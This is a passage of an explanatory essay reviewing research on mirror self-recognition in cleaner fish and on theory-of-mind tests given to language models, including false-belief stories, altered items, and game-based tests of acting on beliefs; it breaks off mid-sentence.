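Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave the mark test to ten cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish. Seven of them attacked the mirror at first, then began behaving strangely in front of it, for example by swimming upside down, about 36 times an hour at the peak. Both behaviors had almost stopped by the tenth day. The researchers then injected a small dot of brown gel under the skin, where it looked like a parasite. Fish have no hands to touch a mark with, but many scrape themselves against rocks or sand to remove irritants, so the researchers counted scraping as an attempt to remove the mark.

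Marks on the head were inconclusive, because most of the fish with those marks had scraped their faces before. Four fish had marks on the throat, which they could see only in the mirror. Three of them scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did so when they had no mark, a transparent mark, or a brown mark with the mirror covered by a sheet. The fish that scraped most often, 16 times, was not one of the seven that had gone through the earlier stages, so those stages may not be the preparation for self-recognition that researchers usually assume.

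Kohda and colleagues set out three possible conclusions: the fish failed the mirror test, it passed and is self-aware, or it passed but passing doesn't show self-awareness. They chose the last because they thought the fish might treat the reflection as part of its own body without having any concept of itself. They warned that anyone who accepts scraping as self-directed in dolphins but not in fish risks "setting moving goal posts". They also rejected taking a pass to mean self-awareness in a chimpanzee but something less in a fish.

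But the same result can mean different things if two subjects reach it in different ways. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test without recognising itself, but that would be no reason to doubt the test when a child passes. Kohda and colleagues are right, though, that critics can't dismiss the fish's result just because it is a fish, and have to suggest how else it might have passed.

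In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup says that wrasse have a "hardwired preoccupation" with parasites, and that the fish may have taken its reflection for another fish and signalled to it to remove a parasite. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) thought the injection probably hurt or itched. The transparent mark showed that this sensation alone did not cause scraping, but feeling and seeing a mark together might. Rhesus monkeys fail the ordinary test, yet they use a mirror to groom around surgical implants in their heads. De Waal therefore put the fish at the level of monkeys rather than apes. He also thinks that self-awareness comes in degrees, and that researchers should stop treating the mirror as a "litmus test" for it.

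*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) tested these suggestions and others from *Self-Recognition in Animals* (Gallup and Anderson, 2020). Gallup and Anderson accept only humans and some great apes as convincing cases of self-recognition.

| Objection | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There were too few fish | Brown throat marks on 14 new fish | All 14 scraped, making 17 of 18 in total |
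| The mark itches | A deeper injection in 6 fish | They scraped equally with and without a mirror, unlike fish with the usual mark |
| Feeling and seeing any mark is enough | Blue and green marks on 6 fish | None scraped until they got a brown mark |
| The fish is signalling to another fish | 6 marked fish, in pairs, facing each other through glass | None scraped |
| The fish has only got used to a reflection in one place | Moving the mirror, with 6 fish | None attacked it |
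| Fish new to mirrors should not pass | Marks on 9 fish before they had seen a mirror | 5 scraped, but less often |

This counts against Gallup's idea that the fish were signalling, since a marked fish on the other side of the glass should have prompted signals too. The colour results make an itch a less likely explanation, because blue and green gel should feel the same as brown. But they also show that the fish respond only to what looks like a parasite, as Gallup had said, whereas chimpanzees investigate meaningless dabs of dye. Kohda and colleagues reply that fish aren't generally curious, so a mark has to matter to them before they respond to it.

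In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) found that fish that had passed the mirror test rarely attacked a photograph of themselves, but attacked pictures of strangers about 20 times in five minutes. They also rarely attacked a picture that combined their own face with a stranger's body, but did attack one that combined a stranger's face with their own body. The researchers then showed eight unmarked fish photographs of themselves with a brown mark added to the throat. Six scraped their own throats, and none did so when shown a photograph of a familiar fish with a mark added. These fish had no injected mark to feel, so de Waal's explanation can't account for their behaviour. However, the effect was small, with one fish responsible for 14 of the 22 scrapes and three scraping only once.

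By this time the researchers had changed their position. In 2019 they had declined to infer self-awareness, and Alex Jordan, a co-author, told Quanta that the mirror test probably wasn't testing for it. The 2023 paper, which Jordan did not co-author, suggests that the fish have "private self-awareness", including a mental image of their own faces. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024) extends the claim to a mental image of the fish's bodies.

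Researchers who argue for self-recognition in animals, like sceptics, can change what counts as success after seeing the results. In 2022 Kohda and colleagues marked nine cleaner fish that had never seen a mirror and expected them to scrape little or not at all when shown one. Five scraped, and the researchers admitted that the result could be used for or against self-recognition. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues again marked nine fish before showing them a mirror, and six scraped within two hours. This time the laboratory took the result as strong evidence that the fish had a sense of self before they saw a mirror. Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association would take longer, but they don't establish how fast such learning could be.

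### The five questions

Dennett, Bennett and Harman raised their objection only after Premack and Woodruff had reported Sarah's success. In a 2016 book, before the wrasse researchers published their results, de Waal distinguished marks that an animal feels from marks that it only sees. Gallup's complaint about parasites seems to date from his reviews of the wrasse paper.

Harman's and Heyes's experiments both have clear pass conditions. Gallup and Anderson also asked for more animals, controls for other explanations, and repeated studies, ideally from different laboratories, all of which researchers can supply. The wrasse studies still fall short on replication by different laboratories, because the main ones all come from the same group in Osaka.

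Researchers have given people most of these tests, and people do not always pass. Three-year-olds fail the Maxi test, and only about 65% of infants pass the mirror test by 18 months. About 40% of chimpanzees pass the mirror test, compared with 94% of the wrasse tested up to 2022. If passing rates measured self-awareness, wrasse would be much more self-aware than chimpanzees, which almost nobody believes. This is a better reason to doubt the test than the fact that a fish passed it.

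The critics' predictions had mixed success. Three-year-olds failed when they had to set aside what they knew, as expected if predicting from facts is easier than predicting from beliefs. The critics' doubts about infants' anticipatory looks were also justified. But the marked wrasse behind glass did not signal to each other, contrary to the critics' prediction.

Some critics changed their minds. Call and Tomasello, who had found no evidence in 2008 that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, helped produce such evidence in 2016. The psychologist Diana Reiss reviewed the first wrasse paper and was not convinced. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (2026), she includes the fish among the species that show self-awareness in the mirror, but only "to some extent". She counts belugas as capable of self-recognition partly because one whale passed one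 of its first mark tests. The fish still seem to face a stricter standard, although the whales did use the mirror in more varied ways.

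## False-belief stories and their altered versions

Philosophers devised the false-belief test for chimpanzees, and psychologists adapted it for children. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) that language models could pass it. Pre-2020 models solved almost none of the test's stories. GPT-3's first version solved about 40%, about as well as children of three and a half, and GPT-3.5 solved about 90%, about as well as seven-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text, since so much text is about people who believe different things.

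*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) paraphrases a dilemma that Kosinski posed to sceptics. They must either accept the standard tests as valid and concede that language models have theory of mind, or deny that the models have it and re-examine the tests, perhaps abandoning them. According to Ullman, Kosinski chose to accept the tests. The dilemma is awkward because psychologists credit a five-year-old with theory of mind for giving the same answers.

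### Forty tasks and their controls

Kosinski revised the study several times in response to reviewers and critics. The final version came out in November 2024 under a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote its 40 tasks in August 2021. Half are about containers with misleading labels, and half about objects that someone moves while another person is away.

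In one task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what is in it, and the correct answer is "popcorn". In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found, and the correct answer is "chocolate".

A model could complete the false-belief story correctly by assuming that people in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three true-belief controls, versions of the story in which Sam's belief is correct. Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, or the label is accurate, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight stories in total. Each has two sentences to complete, and a model solves the task only if it completes all 16 correctly.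 A model that chose between the two foods at random would have a 1 in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) chance of solving it.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and then to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the label tasks and 60% of the tasks with moved objects.

Kosinski compares the 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, using averages from 178 studies of children, but those studies did not use the 16-sentence rule. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would have to complete about 98% of the sentences correctly to solve 75% of the tasks. So the comparison does not mean that GPT-4 made mistakes as often as a six-year-old would.

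Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, it predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction began to shift towards chocolate at the sentence about the false label, and it predicted chocolate with certainty after the sentence saying that Sam didn't look inside. It still predicted that the bag itself contained popcorn. This is better evidence than a total score because it shows that the prediction about Sam changed when her access to the facts changed.

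### Ullman's alterations

Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman had already tested GPT-3.5 in February 2023 on stories edited slightly to change the right answer, much as Trichelair and colleagues had edited Winograd schemas. In the best-known one, Ullman added a sentence to the popcorn story: "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside." Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 nevertheless gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of", and "popcorn" 0%.

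Ullman altered the bag story in four ways. He made four more changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
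| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

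The last change is especially revealing because it adds almost nothing to the story. Anyone keeping track of who did what should find the question about Mark at least as easy as the one about John, but a model that has only learned that people in such stories look in the old place will give the same answer to both.

The results also depended on tiny details of the prompt. When it asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported that it favoured chocolate here too, but later traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space. If an extra space can reverse an answer, a single version of a prompt is weak evidence of either failure or success, though eight errors in the same direction are harder to dismiss.

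### What Ullman concluded

Ullman argues that a failure should outweigh a high average score when it reveals how a machine gets its answers. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be a mistake to give it 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised answers rather than learned a general method.

A machine's failure can outweigh its average score if it fails because it lacks the method. But many people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong without paper, because they would lose track of the intermediate results. So testers first have to rule out auxiliary demands, such as remembering intermediate results.

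Ullman also argues that researchers should be sceptical by default. People see faces in clouds and attribute mental states to the wind, so they are likely to see a mind in a fluent machine whether or not it has one. Default scepticism gives good protection against the ELIZA effect but none against the AI effect, and Ullman doesn't say how much evidence would be enough to overcome it.

Ullman expected that later models might pass the altered items too, but argued that passing would not be enough to show theory of mind. People judge minds partly by what they know about the process behind the behaviour. It would be rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a recording set off by a sensor. Similarly, a false-belief test can be valid for children without being valid for language models, which receive far more text and probably work differently. Ullman cites Block's paper on the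 look-up table in support. He still believes that engineers could in principle reproduce any human mental ability in silicon, including theory of mind.

If that is correct, the dilemma fails, because construct validity always depends on who is taking the test, so the tests can be good and the machine can still lack theory of mind. A harder question, which comes up whenever someone revises a criterion, is how much weight to give to background knowledge about a system. The argument also means that no score on such a test would be enough to show that a machine has theory of mind, and Ullman doesn't say in the paper what further evidence would be enough.

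### Swans, regattas and see-through bags

In later versions of the study, Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. A few failures don't show that the model always fails, or how often it does. This is a fair complaint about the sample size, but it matters less for Ullman's main claim, that GPT-3.5 has no general method for such stories even if it sometimes gets them right.

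Natalie Shapira and colleagues then systematically applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container stories correctly. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were repeatedly making the same mistake. GPT-4 made it even though it did well on Kosinski's controls, in which Sam opens the bag but never sees through it.

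Kosinski also objected that a model might fail because it lacks knowledge that has nothing to do with minds. Children from poor families once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might have failed because it didn't understand transparency.

Pi and colleagues tested this suggestion by adding small pieces of information to 14 of the stories and running each version 20 times. GPT-4's results were as follows.

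| Wording of the story | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

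Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. GPT-4 seems to have missed that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Pi and colleagues treat this as a gap in common sense, but it could just as well be a gap in theory of mind, since knowing that people learn things by seeing them is one of the abilities researchers test for in chimpanzees. The last version also nearly gives the answer away, because if Anna recognises the ice cream, her belief is not hard to work out. Still, GPT-4's improvement shows that it wasn't simply reciting a memorised ending.

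### How people do on the altered items

Ullman called the alterations trivial but did not test people on them. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to Hu and colleagues, Strachan's team also found that people did worse on altered false-belief items than on the originals, but that the models did significantly worse than people on the altered items.

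Strachan and colleagues also found that a test can underrate or overrate a model. GPT-4 seemed bad at noticing a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, while Meta's LLaMA2 seemed better at this than people. Further experiments suggested that GPT-4 could draw the inference but tended not to commit to it. LLaMA2's apparent advantage may have come from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

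Ullman took up these problems in a 2025 paper with Hu and a third researcher. They accept that altered items tend to be more complicated than the originals, so a model may fail them because it has to keep track of more details or reason about physical objects. The wording can also mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' items, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as containing video files, and a new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. A reader may take "confusingly" as a hint that she will get it wrong, and training to be helpful may make a model especially responsive to such hints. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list these auxiliary demands, add controls for them and measure how people do instead of assuming that they would be perfect.

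### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two ideas of what it is to have theory of mind. Suppose that people observe someone's actions A and infer the mental states M behind them. If f is the computation they use and f′ is the model's, then

M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A).

On one view, a model has theory of mind if its answers match people's. On the other, it must also reach those answers in the same way people do. A multiplication table, for example, can match a person's answers to every problem it contains without doing any multiplication.

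This helps explain why studies seemed to contradict one another. Researchers who credited the models with theory of mind had mostly compared the models' answers with people's on ordinary stories, while their critics used altered stories to test how the models reached their answers. GPT-4 could match people on Kosinski's tasks and still use a different computation. It might even succeed by accident. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

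Hu and colleagues prefer the stricter view, which requires that f′ = f. It has the advantage that a machine could meet it, and that researchers could look for evidence inside the machine as well as in its answers. But nobody knows exactly what f is in people, and psychologists disagree about whether it resembles a theory at all. The requirement is also arguably too strict. One of Block's Martians would surely have theory of mind if it kept track of beliefs by a general method, even one unfamiliar to us. It would be more reasonable to require a computation that represents what others believe and works in new situations, whether or not people use the same one.

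### Reasoning models and the altered items

Many newer models produce a reasoning trace, which is text generated before the final answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, running Claude both with and without reasoning.

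GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning got full marks on the story about a transparent container with a false label. The models made only occasional mistakes on the other label stories and on the story in which someone tells the absent person about the move. They did worse on the two kinds of story in which a person returning to the room should see the object, either because the containers are transparent or because the object is on top of them. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers, and every other score was zero.

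In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This looks like the over-learned pattern that Ullman suspected. De Haan and colleagues instead suggest that solving the problem requires picturing the scene, which language models may not be able to do. More simply, the question may be ambiguous. Claude's list of events does not include Adu looking around, so "where will Adu look?" could mean where Adu goes before noticing anything. Ullman had ruled out this reading for GPT-3.5, which still failed when the story included John looking carefully around the room. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, so it is unclear how many people would give Claude's answer.

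Contamination, where a model has trained on the test items, could explain some of the successes. Ullman declined to publish a large set of altered items because a model could train on them, and he apologised in a footnote that the ones he did publish would make things harder for future researchers. Hu and colleagues describe how a company might "train away" failures by adding each published counterexample to a model's training, as one might add products to a multiplication table. They recommend testing models that do not change and that anyone can inspect.

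Memorised examples are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories, and although these used principles from Ullman's paper, so did the stories that the models failed. Claude also did better with its reasoning on than off, even though any memorised examples would have been available either way. With reasoning off, Claude said that a man who had put toys in a shoe box and written "nike shoes" on it himself would believe that it contained shoes, but corrected this when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and that the early failures therefore did not prove a lack of theory of mind.

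Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, that a model trained specifically on false-belief tasks would see false beliefs where there were none. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues that fit this prediction, although the scores do not show what caused the pattern. The test used reworded stories of the Sally-Anne type, some with false beliefs and some with true ones. As OpenAI's o3-mini spent more effort on reasoning, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. With more reasoning, the model said more often that people were mistaken, but it was no better at telling when they were. The larger o1 model also did much better on false beliefs than on true ones,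 but its true-belief score rose with effort.

People who know where an object really is tend to let that knowledge influence their predictions about others. GPT-5 does not seem to do this on simple stories. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it gave almost 100% probability to the place where a mistaken character should look, at every level of reasoning effort. Strictly speaking, it therefore failed to match human behaviour because it was too accurate, much as perfect arithmetic would have revealed that Turing's machine was not human.

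### Forty-one open-weight models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, followed Hu and colleagues' advice to use models that stay fixed. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, on 192 passages built from 12 plots. A character puts something in one place, and someone else moves it, either in the character's presence or not. For each passage, Trott and colleagues calculated

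log odds = log p(old place) − log p(new place),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each ending. The log odds should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to what the character knew. The best were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, not far above guessing. Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. In a further test, several models with around 70 billion parameters all responded to what the character knew, but none did better than the best of the 41.

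One of the best performers was a model that had learned only to predict text. This supports Kosinski's suggestion that some sensitivity to belief can come from text alone, and counts against a strong version of the octopus argument. It also suggests that text alone gave these models less sensitivity to belief than people have. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models and did not let any model reason before it answered, so their results provide little evidence about GPT-5. They also used ordinary false-belief and true-belief stories rather than Ullman's altered versions.

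People were right only 82.7% of the time. If an adult answered Kosinski's belief questions with this accuracy, made independent mistakes and got every reality question right, they would solve about 22% (0.827<sup>8</sup>) of the tasks, which is close to GPT-3.5's score. This calculation is rough, since the stories were different and people's mistakes are probably not independent. But it suggests that a model's score under the 16-sentence rule isn't comparable to people's scores on single questions.

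People also responded to wording that had little to do with what the character knew. They chose the old place more often when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in" than when it began "John looks for the book in". The models did the same, and the effect was about as large in people as in the average model. This may be because people often say "thinks" when they suspect that someone is wrong. Responding to such a cue is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks theory of mind, unless it also shows that people lack it.

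### The five questions

Ullman's altered items came after Kosinski's result, but the reasons for them were older. Psychologists already used true-belief controls with children, and Block had argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on the process as well as the behaviour. Ullman also said, before any model had passed the altered items, that passing them would not be enough, so he did not invent that objection to explain away a success.

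Kosinski's scoring rule is the clearest standard. Ullman gave no pass mark, partly to stop developers from training models to meet it. Hu and colleagues ask that a model perform the same computation as people, which will remain hard to test until psychologists agree on what that computation is. *ToMBench* (2024), a broad set of tests, asks for general and robust theory of mind across many tasks. It proposed this criterion after finding that GPT-4 beat people on false-belief stories. People still led by 86% to 75% overall, and a model could in principle close that gap, so the criterion is less of a moved goalpost than it looks.

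Critics at first assumed that people would pass the altered items. Strachan and colleagues tested people and found that they had some difficulty too, though less than the models. Nobody seems to have tested people on de Haan and colleagues' versions, where a human comparison would matter most.

The critics' suspicions led to correct predictions. Ullman's few examples suggested a failure that Shapira and colleagues then found in GPT-4 across many stories, and GPT-3.5's score fell to a fraction of its earlier level when Kosinski added his own controls. Kosinski and Ullman both expected later models to improve, and the models did, although reasoning models were still failing the stories about objects in plain view in 2026.

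Both sides have changed their positions a little. Ullman concluded his 2023 paper by saying that what language models contain is "probably not Theory-of-Mind, no matter what the label says". In 2025 he and his co-authors called the evidence mixed and acknowledged that a model can fail an altered item for irrelevant reasons, but they still held that passing would not be enough to show theory of mind. Pang and colleagues also thought it premature to credit the models with theory of mind, and asked for the kind of converging evidence that researchers collect about animals.

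Kosinski now presents theory of mind in language models as a possibility and lets readers decide. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny version of Searle's room. He argues that the brain would still understand Chinese, although none of the people in the rooms would, so theory of mind must appear somewhere between a single such neuron and a complete brain. This is a reply to Searle more than to Ullman, who already agreed that a machine could have theory of mind and doubted only that these language models did.

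## Tests that require acting on what others believe

Chimpanzees and babies cannot answer questions about Sally's beliefs, so researchers infer what they understand from their behavior. Language models could answer such questions before they could do much else, and GPT-4 answered most of Kosinski's correctly. Some researchers now argue that a model must also use what it can say about other people's beliefs when it chooses an action. Van Duijn and colleagues think this criticism is more fundamental than complaints about contamination and shortcuts. It would apply even to a model that had never seen a false-belief story.

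### Losing to an opponent who always plays rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs. Psychologists assume that people who can make such a prediction will also use it, but Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming this about language models.

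They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Their measure of functional theory of mind is regret,

Δ = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ),

where rₜ is the model's score in round t and rₜ* is the score that the best possible play would have earned. Against constant rock, the best play is constant paper, which earns 1 point a round. Random play earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

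| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 nearly always predicted its opponent's next move but played barely better than chance. Game theory recommends random play against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but that is a poor reason to keep playing randomly after the opponent has made the same move dozens of times.

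It is less clear that Llama 2 lacked theory of mind. In a later experiment, Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent was about to play, and the model's regret was still 0.238. A player who knows the opponent will play rock and still doesn't choose paper has some problem other than understanding the opponent. Riemer and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt, which is an auxiliary demand.

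The simple learning program keeps a table of how well each move has worked and doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. By the definition above, it still has good functional theory of mind, at least against an opponent that always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues accept this kind of result because they use the term for a capability, however a system achieves it. But this opponent has no beliefs worth tracking, so beating it is weak evidence of theory of mind in the usual sense.

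The model distilled from R1, which writes a reasoning trace, had the opposite problem to Llama 2. It played slightly better than the learning program but predicted barely two-thirds of the moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent that responded to the model's previous moves.

### Paying for mouldy Pringles

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,147 such stories. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

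| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% on a yes-or-no question is well below chance, so the mistake was consistent. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. It made the same mistake about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when told to think step by step, it predicted that the neighbour would call animal control.

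Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness raised its score to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment. It evidently could use the information but often didn't without the reminder. Llama 3.1 405B improved just as much on behaviour, but its judgment score rose only from 10% to 26%.

The wording of the judgment question may partly explain the models' errors. "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Is it sensible to buy mouldy food?", and the answer to that is no. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, but the researchers had kept only stories on which three human annotators agreed.

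Wimmer and Perner already asked children where Maxi would look, so the behaviour question does not test a new capacity. The awareness question is the easier addition. SimpleToM is harder than most false-belief tests because its stories never say who saw or noticed what, so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a Pringles can.

### Tell, ask or pass

In both studies the models' difficulties might come from something other than theory of mind. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game with better controls. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. Players put objects in containers and move them around, and they see what happens only while they are in the room. At the end, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that, A can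 tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, either of which costs half a point, or can pass for free. Here is one scenario:

1. All four players are in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves.
2. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag.
3. B will have to say what is in the bag.

B will say "apple" and score nothing unless A mentions the ball. Telling B loses half a point but gains a whole one, so A should tell. If B had stayed in the room, telling would lose half a point for no gain. If an opponent with the same false belief had to answer instead of B, A should keep quiet.

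Other scenarios test whether the model, playing A, recognises its own ignorance. In one, C puts an apple in the box, A leaves while the others stay, and A will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have changed the contents while A was away, so Ackerman counts asking B as correct.

Ackerman ran 28 models ten times on each of 26 scenarios, and had ten people play each scenario once. Without a reasoning trace, models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance at any of the tasks. The best newer models matched people at judging what others knew or believed, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. GPT-5.2, for example, acted correctly in 98% of the scenarios about its teammate's knowledge and exactly 50% of those about its own, the score it would get by always passing. With a trace, the best models were nearly perfect on every task. People did well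 on all the tasks.

Ackerman then gave some of the more capable models the same scenarios as plain questions, again without a reasoning trace. They named the teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time. Yet when they had to act, they were right in only 64% of the scenarios that mixed true and false beliefs. A common error was to tell teammates things they already knew. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had watched C put in the bag. Such errors could come from excessive helpfulness as much as from bad tracking of beliefs. But when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, accuracy rose to 97%. The models could therefore follow the rules and choose sensible actions when the beliefs were listed for them.

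The models' failures to act on their own ignorance were different, because they often could not say correctly whether they knew something. When Ackerman asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, they were right only 61.5% of the time.

The scoring exaggerates this weakness, though. Let p be the probability that the apple is still in the box. Passing then earns p points on average, while asking a truthful teammate earns 1 − ½ = ½, so asking is better only if

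p < ½.

Nothing in the story implies that players usually swap the objects, and Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily. A player could know it was ignorant and still sensibly pass. The plain question avoids this problem, and the poor results on it suggest that the weakness was real.

The newest models in the study belong to the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. Developers have released stronger models since, so the study cannot show whether the gap still exists. Ackerman does not claim that language models are inherently unable to represent their own ignorance without a reasoning trace and recommends testing new models as they come out.

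### Opponents who adapt

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used opponents that were harder to predict than one that always plays rock. They compared 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a few models) with 251 people in two economic games. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the employer is a program that chooses whether to inspect. The program learns from the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices affect what the employee expects.

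Across 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less because it shirked in 95% of rounds, but it matched people when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. The prompt also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though its predictions were worse than random guessing. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

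The second game was rock, paper, scissors, with letters in place of the familiar names. Players faced opponents at three levels of sophistication, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level, and it was the only player whose results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated. However, the models received a list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would have strengthened the comparison.

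*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model can create beliefs in others. The player moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms so that the characters end up with particular true or false beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of false-belief tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its success depended more on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions. On false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions as when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well either way, so the gap between knowing and doing is not a permanent feature of language models.

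### How models keep belief and reality apart

All these studies infer what a model represents from its choices. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked inside open-weight models. If such a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red, it can answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. Steele and colleagues investigated how by copying small parts of the model's internal activity from one run to another:

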